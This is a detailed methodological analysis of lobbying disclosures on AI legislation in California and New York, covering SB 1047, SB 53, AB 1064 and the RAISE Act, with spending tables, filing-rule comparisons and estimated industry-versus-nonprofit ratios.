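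Workday, which makes personnel software, listed "AB 2930" and then Senate bills 892, 1047, 2930 and 3211. The last two are Assembly bill numbers, so the list has five entries for four bills, with AB 2930 entered twice. Splitting the total equally among the entries would give SB 1047 20% instead of 25%. A search for AB 3211 would miss Workday. Socure listed AB 2023 in one quarter and AB 2013 in the next, with its other ten numbers unchanged, which is probably a typing error.

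Other entries are ambiguous. Amazon's report for October to December 2024, which appears in the lobbying records for the California privacy bill *AB 1008* (2024), still lists SB 1047 after its veto. The entry could be left over from an earlier report, or Amazon could have been discussing what should replace the bill. The report names six bills, along with "artificial intelligence", alcohol policy and warehouse policy. An equal split could divide the spending by six or by nine, and no rule settles which.

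Comparing a client's report with its lobbying firm's report catches some of these problems. RELX, a publishing and data company, listed SB 1047 in its third-quarter report, but its firm, which received $18,000, listed only AB 2388 and SB 892. RELX should therefore be counted among the bill's filers, but the fee should be left out of the SB 1047 total. A few filers report more than the form requires. The California Land Title Association, for example, sorts its bills by position and put SB 1047 under "oppose" in both the second and third quarters.

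### Reused bill numbers

Bill numbers restart each session and lobbying reports do not name the session, so a database that gathers every report mentioning "AB 1008" since that bill's introduction will also include reports about later bills with the same number. The California Legislature records for AB 1008, a privacy bill that became law in September 2024, include filings from early 2025 by the property company Majestic Realty, the city of Pismo Beach and San Luis Obispo County. These filers almost certainly meant a new AB 1008.

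A bill's subject can also change within one session. In 2023, the organisations lobbying on AB 1008 included zoos, solar developers and a desert land trust, because the bill was then about protecting the western Joshua tree. In June 2024 its author rewrote it as a privacy bill. A total for the whole session would wrongly count the earlier lobbying, including SeaWorld's, as lobbying on personal data.

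The frontier AI bills have the same problem. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that SB 1243 amended the Political Reform Act in the 2023–2024 session and dealt with civil actions in the 2025–2026 session. The Senate numbers its bills in order, so the later session must have its own SB 1047, unrelated to Wiener's. Anyone totalling lobbying on his bill should use reports for January to September 2024 and treat later mentions as suspect. SB 53 will be harder to separate, because once the next session's Senate bills are numbered, "SB 53" could mean a new bill or the frontier AI law, which companies may still be lobbying on as the state carries it out. The other bills listed with it will sometimes show which one is meant.

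### Keyword searches

Searching for words instead of bill numbers avoids false matches from reused numbers but creates others. Federal reports often describe a subject without naming a bill. *Feeling the Elephant*, a study of federal AI disclosures by the blogger cainhillier, gives the example of a filing for the last quarter of 2024, which shows that Microsoft paid the firm West Front Strategies $60,000 to lobby on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and several other subjects. The filing does not show which of them took up the firm's time. The keyword search also missed two further sections, on competition policy and two patent bills, that cainhillier thought were almost certainly relevant to AI. An equal split of the fee would give AI about $8,600 if only the seven subjects in the main section count, or $6,000 if competition policy and the two patent bills count too.

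The search terms are also unreliable. A search for "safety" found filings about protecting children online as well as AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A search for federal "preemption", which means overriding state law, found almost nothing but filings about financial regulation from before mid-2025. Searching for "antitrust" would have added so many unrelated filings that cainhillier left it out.

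A broad list of keywords inflates the total. Bloomberg Government's list includes "internet of things", "smart glasses" and "autonomous vehicles". Its article *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) ties all the revenue of one small firm, Jeffries Strategies, to AI because its clients are Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told the reporters that anyone who had worked on technology policy had probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. Some of the growth in AI lobbying may therefore be old work under a new name.

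Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that a narrow list of search terms misses some lobbying. For example, their search would not have caught a filer that lobbied on data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure". Using a definition of AI lobbying that included data centres and autonomous vehicles, they found more than 1,000 clients in 2025. The OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout found 774 organisations that year.

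Searching California lobbying reports for a bill number alone can miss companies that may have lobbied on the bill. Indeed, the job-search company, reported lobbying the legislature on "Artificial Intelligence/Privacy" in the summer of 2024 without listing SB 1047. A search for "artificial intelligence" would find the report, but only Indeed could confirm whether its lobbying included the bill.

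## Sacramento: the figures from 2024 to 2026

California publishes each lobbying report separately and does not total them by cause, so the best annual totals come from journalists who added up the reports. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) gives company totals for 2025 and a few for 2024. A second CalMatters count, from August 2026 and republished by KPBS (2026), covers January to June 2026. Lima-Strong's *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025) covers the trade associations' filings for the first half of 2025. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* covers Google's spending from July to September 2024.

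All of these figures cover everything the organisation lobbied on, so each is an upper bound for any AI bill.

### The totals by group and year

| Group | Filer | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Meta | | At least $4.6 million, full year, CalMatters | |
| | Google | About $10 million, full year, CalMatters; almost $11 million, July–September alone, LAist | Over $3.5 million, full year, CalMatters | |
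| | OpenAI | Nearly $140,000, full year, CalMatters | Over $155,000, full year, CalMatters | |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | None reported, full year, CalMatters | Over $200,000, full year, CalMatters | Nearly $90,000, half year, KPBS |
| Other technology companies | Amazon | | Over $1.7 million, full year, KPBS | Over $500,000, half year, KPBS |
| Venture firms and their coalition | Andreessen Horowitz | | About $300,000, full year, CalMatters | |
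| | American Innovators Network | | $40,000, January–June, Lima-Strong | |
| Trade associations | TechNet | | Nearly $200,000, January–June, Lima-Strong | |
| | Chamber of Progress | | Nearly $200,000, January–June, Lima-Strong | |
| | CCIA | | $60,000, January–June, Lima-Strong | |
| | Silicon Valley Leadership Group | | | Over $100,000, half year, KPBS |
| | Data Center Coalition | | | About $60,000, half year, KPBS |
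| AI safety groups | Encode | | | |
| | Secure AI Project | | | |
| | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | | | |
| Allied advocacy groups | Economic Security California Action | | | |
| | TechEquity | | Nearly $200,000 on "state issue advocacy", full year, CalMatters | |
| | Common Sense Media | | Over $94,000, January–June, Lima-Strong | |
| | Tech Oversight California | | $1,500, January–June, Lima-Strong | |

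A blank cell means that none of these counts has a figure for that filer and period, so the filer may still have spent money on lobbying. Anthropic's 2024 cell is different, because CalMatters found that the company first reported lobbying expenses in California in 2025.

The journalists rounded most of the figures, some down ("over $3.5 million") and some up ("nearly $200,000"). Most of the large companies' figures are minimums.

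CalMatters' two largest figures for 2025, $3.5 million for Google and $4.6 million for Meta, fit those in Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026), which put Google at more than $3 million and Meta at nearly $5 million. Both counts draw on the same filings, so their agreement is good evidence that the numbers were copied correctly, but it doesn't show whether the companies reported everything.

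Amended reports could still change any of these totals. Capitol Weekly's *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle* also warns that extracting numbers from Cal-Access in bulk can let wrongly formatted entries slip through.

### Google's summer of 2024

Google's 2024 figure is the largest in the table, and nearly all of it comes from one quarter. According to LAist, Google spent almost $11 million from July to September, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. It was the highest-spending lobbyist employer in California that quarter.

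Google's spending in one quarter cannot exceed its spending for the whole year, so the quarterly figure of $11 million conflicts with the annual figure of $10 million. CalMatters may have rounded down, or counted only what Google spent on the two fights it mentions, over AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. Google may also have amended a report. The quarterly figure is more specific, so Google probably spent at least $11 million in 2024.

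Much of this money passed through a trade association, CCIA. LAist reported in a separate article that Google had paid it $7 million. The payment must date from before 2025, because Google's total for all of 2025 was only about half that, and the summer of 2024 is the only quarter in these counts large enough to contain it. Both organisations have to report the money, so adding CCIA's total for that year to Google's counts up to $7 million twice. The journalists who compiled the annual totals said the filings did not show whether a payment had gone to another lobbyist employer or to a consultant, so this double counting is hard to remove from a statewide sum.

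CCIA listed 25 bills, including SB 1047, in its filings for July to September 2024, which are reproduced in California Legislature records. If CCIA spent the whole $7 million in that quarter, the upper-bound method assigns all of it to SB 1047 and the equal-split method assigns $280,000. Neither is a good estimate. AB 886, a bill to make large platforms pay news publishers, was on the same list and directly threatened Google's search business, so it probably took much more than a twenty-fifth of the money.

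Without Google, the frontier developers' known total for 2024 falls from about $10 million to $140,000, all of it spent by OpenAI. Meta's total for that year is missing, but it must be well below $4.6 million, since CalMatters found that Meta spent far more in 2025 than in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010.

Some of Meta's 2024 spending appears in California Legislature records. From January to March, it paid the firm Fernandez Jensen Kimmelshue $48,000 to lobby on 24 bills, including SB 1047, an average of $2,000 a bill. Meta's payments to the firm since January 2023 totaled $240,000, which equals five quarters at $48,000, so Meta was apparently paying this fee for a year before SB 1047 existed. Chamber of Progress paid its own firm $30,000 for the quarter and $150,000 in total, also equal to five quarters at the same rate. Fees like these would have continued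 if Wiener had never written the bill. By spring, Meta's own report listed 34 bills.

### Andreessen Horowitz against SB 1047

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent of SB 1047, but none of these counts include its 2024 lobbying total. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The firm claimed on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator organised a letter in which startups claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software, a claim Wiener called "categorically false".

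Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied directly. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. Lovely is openly hostile to the campaign, but readers can check the hiring in the state's lobbying registrations.

CalMatters described the $300,000 that Andreessen Horowitz spent on lobbying in 2025 as a record, so the firm must have reported less than that for the whole of 2024, including its work on SB 1047. Its 2024 total was under 3 per cent of Google's. CalMatters discussed the firm as an investor in cryptocurrency companies and compared it with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that spent $200,000, so even the 2025 figure is not all for AI.

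A campaign can be prominent and still account for little of the spending in the filings. A website and a form letter cost little. An adviser who knows the governor may charge no more than any other lobbyist, and the filing would list only the fee.

Larger companies were also opposing the bill by then, though less visibly. When SB 1047 reached the Assembly Judiciary Committee, after the privacy committee's hearing, the staff analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, IBM as opposed and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer. Transformer added that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill themselves or members of associations that were, but cautioned that a member does not necessarily share all its association's positions. Anthropic, for example, was among these companies in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 a year later.

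### What the companies were fighting in 2025

In 2025 Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz together spent about $10.3 million on lobbying, a large but not extraordinary sum for Sacramento. Fossil fuel companies spent almost $34 million lobbying the state that year, according to a Politico analysis cited by CalMatters. CalMatters' headline figure of $39 million for technology matches that only because it includes election money and donations.

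The evidence suggests that the 2025 increase was more a reaction to AB 1064 than to SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms such as encouraging suicide. Newsom vetoed the bill. Google and Meta both listed AB 1064, and both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, according to Daily Journal.

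Bauer-Kahan said in February 2026 that social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to defeat her bill. Daily Journal found this hard to verify, and nobody could verify it exactly from quarterly reports, but the size of the increase makes it plausible.

The trade associations TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the American Innovators Network were also active on AB 1064, on SB 243, a milder bill on AI companions, and on many other bills. TechNet spent about $10,000 on online advertisements against AB 1064. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 advertisements in about three months, according to Lima-Strong, who checked Meta's public library of political ads. More than two dozen of these opposed AB 1064, dozens of others opposed another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills, and several warned in general terms against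 AI "red tape".

The network therefore spent more on advertisements that summer than the $40,000 it reported spending on lobbying in the first half of the year. Lima-Strong published in September, before the July-to-September reports came out, and expected that quarter to be the peak. His half-year totals should be read as covering the quieter months, and doubling them would not give a reliable figure for 2025. They also don't show the cost of opposing SB 53, because the associations worked on many other bills.

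### OpenAI and Anthropic spend like nonprofits

OpenAI began lobbying California officials in 2024, the year of SB 1047, and spent nearly $140,000 that year and over $155,000 in 2025. Anthropic spent over $200,000 in 2025. TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on what CalMatters called state issue advocacy. Common Sense Media, another allied group, spent over $94,000 in six months.

Meta spent roughly 30 times as much as OpenAI in 2025. In 2024, Amazon paid one outside firm, Pinnacle Advocacy, a quarterly fee equivalent to $138,000 a year, almost exactly what OpenAI spent on all its California lobbying that year.

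The two companies' totals leave out lobbying by trade associations on their behalf. For example, CalMatters found no sign in the filings that Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft was lobbying legislators directly on the 2026 data centre bills. But Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Data Center Coalition, which spent about $60,000 in six months opposing nearly every bill that would have regulated data centres.

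TechEquity's figure is for "issue advocacy," which may not mean exactly the same thing as the grand total on a lobbying report, and CalMatters did not break it down between the two names under which TechEquity files. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic therefore shows that the budgets are of similar size, but it is not precise enough to rank them.

### The missing totals for AI safety groups

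These counts include no figures for AI safety groups, although Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund each sponsored SB 1047, SB 53 or both. They also omit Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored both bills.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the journalists were looking for large spenders. CalMatters was writing about technology companies, and the only pro-regulation nonprofit whose spending it reported was TechEquity, whose founder it had interviewed. Lima-Strong looked at organisations active on companion chatbots. A group that spent $60,000 promoting SB 53 would not have interested either of them. Some of these groups may also have fallen below the reporting threshold or filed under another name.

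The gap affects every published comparison between the two sides, because the counts are nearly complete for the biggest companies and missing for the nonprofits. Filling it would take little work, since four organisations would have filed at most 40 quarterly reports in total from January 2024 to June 2026, plus any amendments, if each used one legal entity.

### 2026 so far

The 2026 figures cover January to June and were dominated by lobbying on data centres. Companies and utilities were lobbying on seven bills about data centres' electricity costs, water use and environmental review. The bills were close to final votes when CalMatters published in late August.

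Amazon spent over $500,000 lobbying on 33 bills, including several about data centres and others about antitrust or AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose members include Apple and Amazon, spent over $100,000 and was on course for its highest annual total since tracking began in 2005.

Anthropic spent nearly $90,000 on lobbying in 2026. It had a lobbyist working on data centre policy, but a spokesperson said the company neither supported nor opposed any specific bill in California and wanted to work with legislators on AI safety and other issues.

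Pacific Gas & Electric, the utility, spent $2.86 million on lobbying from April to June, more than Amazon spent in all of the first half of the year. A spokesperson told CalMatters that less than 5 per cent of that went on data centre issues, or about $143,000 at most. Filers rarely provide such estimates, and nobody outside the company can check this one. The upper-bound method would have counted the whole $2.86 million, which is at least 20 times too much if the estimate is right. The totals for Google and Meta, which have not published a similar breakdown, may also be too high.

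By June 2026, Amazon had spent less than a third of its 2025 total, and Anthropic less than half. These figures don't indicate a cutback, because spending is concentrated in the second half of the year, as Google's was in 2024 and 2025 and Meta's was in 2025.

The reports for July to September 2026 were due on 31 October and cover the final votes on the data centre bills. Their totals should go in a separate column, with the half-year figures kept, so that readers can compare the same months across years.

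All interests paid lobbying firms a total of $83.5 million from January to March 2026 and $93.4 million from April to June, according to Capitol Weekly. Anthropic's $90,000 is about 0.05% of the combined amount.

### Three ratios for 2025

Only 2025 has figures for both industry and the nonprofits, so it is the only year for which a ratio means anything. On the industry side there are three reasonable totals:

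- All filers: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz for the full year, plus the three trade associations and the American Innovators Network for the first half. The total is about $10.8 million.
- Frontier developers only: Meta, Google and OpenAI, about $8.3 million.
- AI-focused filers only: OpenAI for the full year and the American Innovators Network for the first half, about $195,000.

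The AI safety groups' totals are missing, and the only available substitute is spending by allied groups. TechEquity over the full year, and Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California over the first half, spent about $295,000 combined. Anthropic belongs to neither side, and the table shows the effect of counting it on one.

| Industry total used | Anthropic left out | Anthropic counted as industry | Anthropic counted with the nonprofits |
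|---|---|---|---|
| All filers | Industry, 36 to 1 | Industry, 37 to 1 | Industry, 22 to 1 |
| Frontier developers only | Industry, 28 to 1 | Industry, 29 to 1 | Industry, 17 to 1 |
| AI-focused filers only | Nonprofits, 1.5 to 1 | Industry, 1.3 to 1 | Nonprofits, 2.5 to 1 |

In the same year's filings, industry outspent the nonprofits 37 to 1 or the nonprofits outspent industry 2.5 to 1, depending on which companies are counted. Most of the difference comes from Meta and Google, which account for about three-quarters of the all-filers total and are not AI-focused filers. Amazon also trains its own AI models, and moving it into the frontier developers' row would raise that row's ratio from 28 to 34.

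Counting Anthropic with industry hardly changes the large ratios, because its $200,000 is small next to $10.8 million. Counting it with the nonprofits cuts those ratios by about 40 per cent, because its spending increases the nonprofits' total by two-thirds. In the AI-focused row, which side spent more depends on where Anthropic is counted.

The missing groups are unlikely to change the large ratios much. To bring the all-filers ratio down to 10 to 1, the AI safety groups and Economic Security California Action would together have had to spend about $780,000 in 2025, five times what OpenAI spent. That is possible but would be surprising. The comparison in the AI-focused row could change much more easily. A strict version would compare $195,000 with the AI safety groups alone and leave out the allied groups, whose wider agendas make them a poor match for OpenAI. Two AI safety groups could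 nearly equal that sum by each paying a lobbying firm $24,000 a quarter, the fee TechEquity Action paid in the summer of 2024. Until someone adds up the filings, there is no support for a claim that either side's AI-focused organisations spent more on lobbying.

These totals don't show how much of Meta's and Google's lobbying money concerned AI. Even on the generous assumption that the allied groups spent every dollar on AI, the frontier developers outspent them unless Meta and Google put less than 2 per cent of their lobbying totals into it. That share is implausibly low, since both companies listed AB 1064 and Google described generative AI as one of its lobbying subjects. Industry therefore almost certainly outspent the allied groups on AI in general, by anything from a small margin to 28 to 1. The totals don't show which side spent more on SB 53 alone.

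Lima-Strong's comparison is narrower but the best matched, because it counts several organisations over the same six months and from the same kind of filing. In the first half of 2025, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the American Innovators Network together spent about $500,000, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California together spent about $95,500, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. The comparison excludes the technology companies' own lobbying and the AI safety groups. Comparing only selected organisations could reverse the result, since Common Sense Media spent more than twice as much as the American Innovators Network.

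## Albany: the rules and the figures

The American Innovators Network agreed to pay lobbying firms more than $250,000 in 2025, the best-documented sum in the fight over the RAISE Act. The figure comes from contracts, so it may differ from what the network paid. New York requires lobbyists to file these contracts and California does not, one of several differences that affect comparisons between the two states.

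The New York Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government (COELIG) collects the filings. It replaced an earlier ethics commission in July 2022, according to a guide for nonprofits by Alliance for Justice (2022).

### Who has to file

In New York, a lobbyist must register and report once pay and expenses for lobbying exceed $5,000 in a calendar year. The total includes lobbying of state and local government on any subject. The state's regulation on *Reportable Lobbying Activity*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, treats an organisation that lobbies for itself as its own lobbyist, so the same threshold applies to a nonprofit that sends its own staff to Albany. A lobbying firm that passes $5,000 across all its clients must register every client, however little that client pays.

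If an AI safety group pays its policy director $120,000 a year, eleven working days of her time cost just over $5,000. The group has to file in New York if she spends that long on lobbying in a year. New York doesn't count lobbyists' travel, lodging and meals. If she spread the same eleven days over several months in Sacramento, she would not meet California's test for a lobbyist, and the group could stay under that state's filing threshold of $5,000 in a quarter.

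A group that campaigned equally hard in both states might appear only in New York's records, so a missing registration is better evidence of low spending in New York than in California.

### Contracts, lobbyists' reports and clients' reports

A lobbyist must register within 15 days of agreeing to work for a client, and registrations last for a two-year period. The regulation on the *Lobbyist Statement of Registration*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires a signed contract or a form with the same information. Either document must give the start and end dates, the pay for lobbying, and whether the lobbyist will provide other services. The registration also lists the subjects, the bills known at the time and the officials the lobbyist expects to approach.

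A lobbyist must amend a registration within ten days if the pay or the end date changes, but not to add a new subject. A firm that registered in January 2025 to lobby on privacy could have started work on the RAISE Act in May without amending its registration. The notes to the public dataset of registrations, *Lobbyist Statement of Registration*, call each one a "forward-looking document", meaning that it records what the lobbyist plans to do.

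Lobbyists report their activity every two months, within 15 days of the end of each period. *Lobbyist Bi-Monthly Reports*, a regulation in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires them to list the bill numbers, their pay and expenses for the period, and the officials or committees they lobbied. They report costs when they incur them, so a fee for work in August belongs in the July–August report even if the client pays in October. California firms report a fee when they receive it. Each New York report covers only its own period, except that the first report from someone who starts mid-year goes back to January. A reader can therefore add up the year's reports without the running totals that cause trouble in California.

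Clients report twice a year, by 15 July and 15 January. The text of the law, New York State Senate's *Semi-annual reports* (2022), requires them to cover the same bills and payments as the firms' reports, along with some donors. As in California, adding the clients' and firms' reports together counts each fee twice.

The clients' reports alone can miss organisations that lobby entirely through their own staff. Such an organisation can skip the client report, except for the part about donors, if it files the two-monthly reports, according to the regulation on the *Client Semi-Annual Report* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations. An AI safety group that never hired a firm may therefore appear only in the lobbyists' data, while a company with several outside firms appears in both.

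Clients and lobbyists both report the same fees, which helps catch mistakes. For 2025, COELIG found $23.47 million in differences between their reports, equal to about 6 per cent of all lobbying spending that year, and resolved 92.4 per cent of them. Instacart, which files under its legal name, Maplebear, reported paying Tusk Strategies $630,000, but Tusk reported receiving $420,000. Montefiore Einstein reported paying another firm, Mirram Group, $150,000, but Mirram reported nothing from Montefiore. These cases are in COELIG's *For Fourth Consecutive Year, Lobbying Spending Reaches New High*. Anyone totalling a few AI filings should check both the client's and the lobbyist's reports, because a single error of this size could be larger than a nonprofit's entire budget for the RAISE Act.

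New York's bill lists can also include the same bill twice, because the Senate and Assembly number their versions separately. The RAISE Act, for example, was S6953 in the Senate and A6453 in the Assembly. If a client lists both numbers and four other bills, dividing its spending equally among the entries gives the RAISE Act a third of the money, rather than the fifth it would get as one of five bills.

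Work on a bill before its introduction also counts as lobbying, but the report can't give a figure for it. Bores told Transformer that he had given the top AI companies one draft in the autumn of 2024 and another that December. Some offered "very substantive engagement", and others, including venture firms in California, did not negotiate over the text. A search for the bill's numbers would miss any paid work on those drafts.

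### When an advertisement counts as lobbying

New York treats an advertisement, website or rally as grassroots lobbying if it refers to a bill or other government action, takes a clear position on it and includes a "call to action". The regulation, which Justia reproduces, defines a call to action as asking people to contact an official, giving an official's contact details, or supplying a petition or message to send. Reportable costs can include consultants, sponsored posts and staff time.

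The American Innovators Network's web page against the RAISE Act clearly passes this test, because the network used it to tell readers to ask Hochul to veto the act and to invite them to take action through a form. A second page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, is labelled as paid for by the network and urges people to act "to protect New York startups". It would count if its form sent a message to an official. Some of the network's advertisements on X are more doubtful. They warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs", and an advertisement with only that message and no link to a petition or form letter would not be lobbying under the rule.

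Personal requests can also count as grassroots lobbying. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, Bores claimed in June 2025 that representatives of Andreessen Horowitz were calling New York's members of Congress, urging them to speak out against the bill. The calls would count if the firm asked the members to contact Hochul, but probably not if it only wanted them to criticise the bill in public, because nobody would be delivering a message to a state official.

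Advertising that passes the test counts towards the client's expenses and can make up most of its total lobbying spending. Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group backed by Uber, reported $12.7 million in lobbying from January to June 2026, of which $12.6 million was for expenses such as marketing and advertising. A comparison limited to lobbyists' fees would have left out 99 per cent of that spending. Streetsblog Empire State's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026) took the figures from COELIG's preliminary data.

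### Which clients have to name their donors

A client must also disclose who funded its lobbying if it spends more than $15,000 on New York lobbying in a year and that is at least 3 per cent of its total spending. It must name each source that gave more than $2,500 for the lobbying and state the amounts. Gifts from a company and its subsidiary count as one source, so $1,500 from each would have to be disclosed.

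The 3 per cent test favours large national organisations. A nonprofit that spends $50,000 of a $1 million budget on lobbying in New York is at 5 per cent and has to name its donors. One that spends the same amount from a $3 million budget is under 2 per cent and does not have to.

The law exempts several kinds of organisation:

- Charities with federal tax status under section 501(c)(3) that have registered with the state. Federal law limits how much such charities can lobby.
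- Some advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby much more freely. A group qualifies only if its main work is in an area where COELIG has found that naming donors would probably expose them to harm, threats or reprisals. The law gives civil rights and civil liberties as examples.
- Government bodies.

AI policy is not among the areas the law names. A 501(c)(4) group that campaigns on AI would therefore have to name its donors unless COELIG exempted the whole field or particular donors at risk. A charity working on the same bill would not have to name its donors. If a charity gives a 501(c)(4) group staff time, office space or other support worth more than $2,500, the group must disclose the charity's name and the value of the support, but the charity's own donors stay private.

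Trade associations benefit from a separate exception for membership dues. The regulation on *Contribution Reporting Requirements*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires filers to enter a contribution as $0 if it consists only of dues, so a company listed at $0 may have paid a large amount. Google's dues to TechNet would be no more visible in New York than they are in California.

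The American Innovators Network's contracts were well above the $15,000 threshold, so its client reports should name its larger donors if the 3 per cent test applies, the network has no exemption and the money was not dues. Andreessen Horowitz's own filings might not include its payments to the network. Under New York's rules, a coalition with a president or treasurer files its own reports, and its members must not report their contributions. Members of a coalition with neither officer report what they put in. If the network has incorporated, it isn't a coalition under the rules and files like any other client.

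### What each state reveals

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for an organisation with no lobbyist | $5,000 in a quarter | More than $5,000 in a year |
| Reports | Every quarter | Every two months from lobbyists, every six from clients |
| Delay after the period ends | About a month | About two weeks |
| Lobbying contract | Not filed | Filed with the registration |
| Officials lobbied | Not listed | Listed |
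| Amount spent on each bill | Not listed | Not listed |
| Filer's position on each bill | Not listed | Not listed, but a contract may reveal it |
| Lobbying of local government | Excluded | Included |
| Overheads such as rent | Lobbying share included | Excluded |
| Donors | Members of a formal coalition only | Larger donors to some clients |

The most useful addition in New York's reports is the list of officials lobbied. A technology company's report for November 2025 that names the governor's office and lists S6953, the RAISE Act, is good evidence that the company was lobbying Hochul on the bill. California's reports list a bill for the whole quarter and don't separate lobbying of a committee from lobbying of the governor.

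California's figures isolate state lobbying better than New York's, which combine lobbying in Albany with lobbying of city and county governments. A company's New York total therefore includes what it spends to influence New York City's council, though registrations record whether the lobbying is state, local or both. The city also has its own register, and an organisation above the city's reporting threshold must report the same work there, so adding the city and state totals counts that work twice.

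The same campaign would therefore produce different totals in the two states. A small AI safety group that works only on state bills would have a larger total in California because of the difference in overheads. For a company with business before the city, local lobbying could easily affect the totals more than overheads do.

Penalties are a little heavier in New York. A lobbyist who registers more than 180 days late owes a fee of $2,000, or $1,000 for a first-time filer, and COELIG can seek up to $25,000 from someone who knowingly leaves out information. Its 737 audits in 2025 led to findings or recommendations on nearly half of the filings concerned. COELIG also found that 25 registered filers had not itemised advertising or event expenses totalling $864,329, which are the entries that would show a campaign against a bill.

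### What is known about spending on the RAISE Act

The American Innovators Network's contracts were for lobbying in Albany and across New York State in 2025. Its grassroots contract with J Strategies was for "hyperlocal activation services". On a California form, a payment for such work might appear as an amount and the letter "P", for public affairs.

A contract's value can differ greatly from the amount spent. For example, a client might agree to pay a firm $15,000 a month from June to December.

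| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the contract | $105,000 |
| Spent by the end of the legislative session in June | $15,000 |
| Spent if the client ends the contract in September | $60,000 |

The network's $250,000 is like the $105,000 in this example, so it can't fairly be compared with the $40,000 that the network reported spending in California in the first half of 2025. Some of the money went toward lobbying on other bills. City & State (2025) reported that the network's memo to legislators that June opposed the RAISE Act and other AI legislation. The $250,000 is a fair upper bound for the network's lobbying on AI, but it overstates spending on the RAISE Act alone.

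Transformer estimated that the network spent a total of "at least $300,000" opposing AI regulation in the state, presumably including some of its advertising. If J Strategies or another firm bought advertisements under its contract, adding the full cost of the advertising to the value of the contracts would count that money twice.

Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The bill had passed a month earlier, and Clark had already called some of its definitions too broad or unclear and "a real risk to smaller companies". Any lobbying Anthropic did in the state earlier in the year should have cost no more than $5,000. Anthropic may have registered to try to get the bill changed or to get it signed, and New York's forms don't show which.

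Bloomberg Government found in COELIG's data that several large technology companies have increased their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act (Bloomberg Government, *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying*, 2025).

COELIG's *Preliminary Lobbying Spending Reaches New Pinnacle* (2026) lists the ten clients that spent the most on lobbying in New York in 2025, from the Coalition for New York's Future, at $3.6 million, to the property company Maddd Equities, at $1.8 million. No AI developer, venture firm or technology trade association was on the list. Unless later corrections changed the order, each such organization spent no more than about $1.8 million on lobbying in the state that year, on all subjects and at every level of government.

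Meta reported spending at least $4.6 million on lobbying in California in 2025, so it spent at most about two-fifths as much in New York. Google spent at most about half as much in New York as in California. The $1.8 million ceiling has two weaknesses. COELIG bases its ranking mainly on client reports, so it could miss an organisation that lobbied only through its own staff. It also ranks each client separately, so a parent company could exceed the ceiling if a subsidiary's spending were added. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, files under its own name and reported $1.1 million in the first half of 2026.

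| Group | Filer | Contract value, 2025 | Reported as spent, 2025 | Other evidence on the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture firms and their coalition | American Innovators Network | Over $250,000, Transformer | | Asked for a veto |
| | Andreessen Horowitz | | | Backed the network |
| Frontier developers | Meta | | | Lobbied on bills like it |
| | Alphabet | | | Lobbied on bills like it |
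| | OpenAI | | | Welcomed the amended law |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | | | Registered in July 2025 |
| Trade associations | Tech:NYC | | | Criticised the bill as passed |
| | TechNet | | | |
| | Chamber of Progress | | | Asked for a veto |
| AI safety groups | Encode | | | Supported the bill |
| | Secure AI Project | | | |
| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | | | |
| Allied advocacy groups | Tech Oversight Project | | | Supported the bill throughout the 2025 session |

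A blank cell again means an unknown amount. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, mostly in Washington. The last entry comes from The Tech Oversight Project's (2025) own statement on the signing.

The only dollar figure in the table is for an opponent of the bill, so the table can't be used to calculate a ratio of the two sides' spending. If Encode had hired a firm for $10,000 a month, it would have committed $120,000 over the year, about half as much as the network. If it had relied on a few visits by its own staff, it might have spent less than $5,000 and filed nothing.

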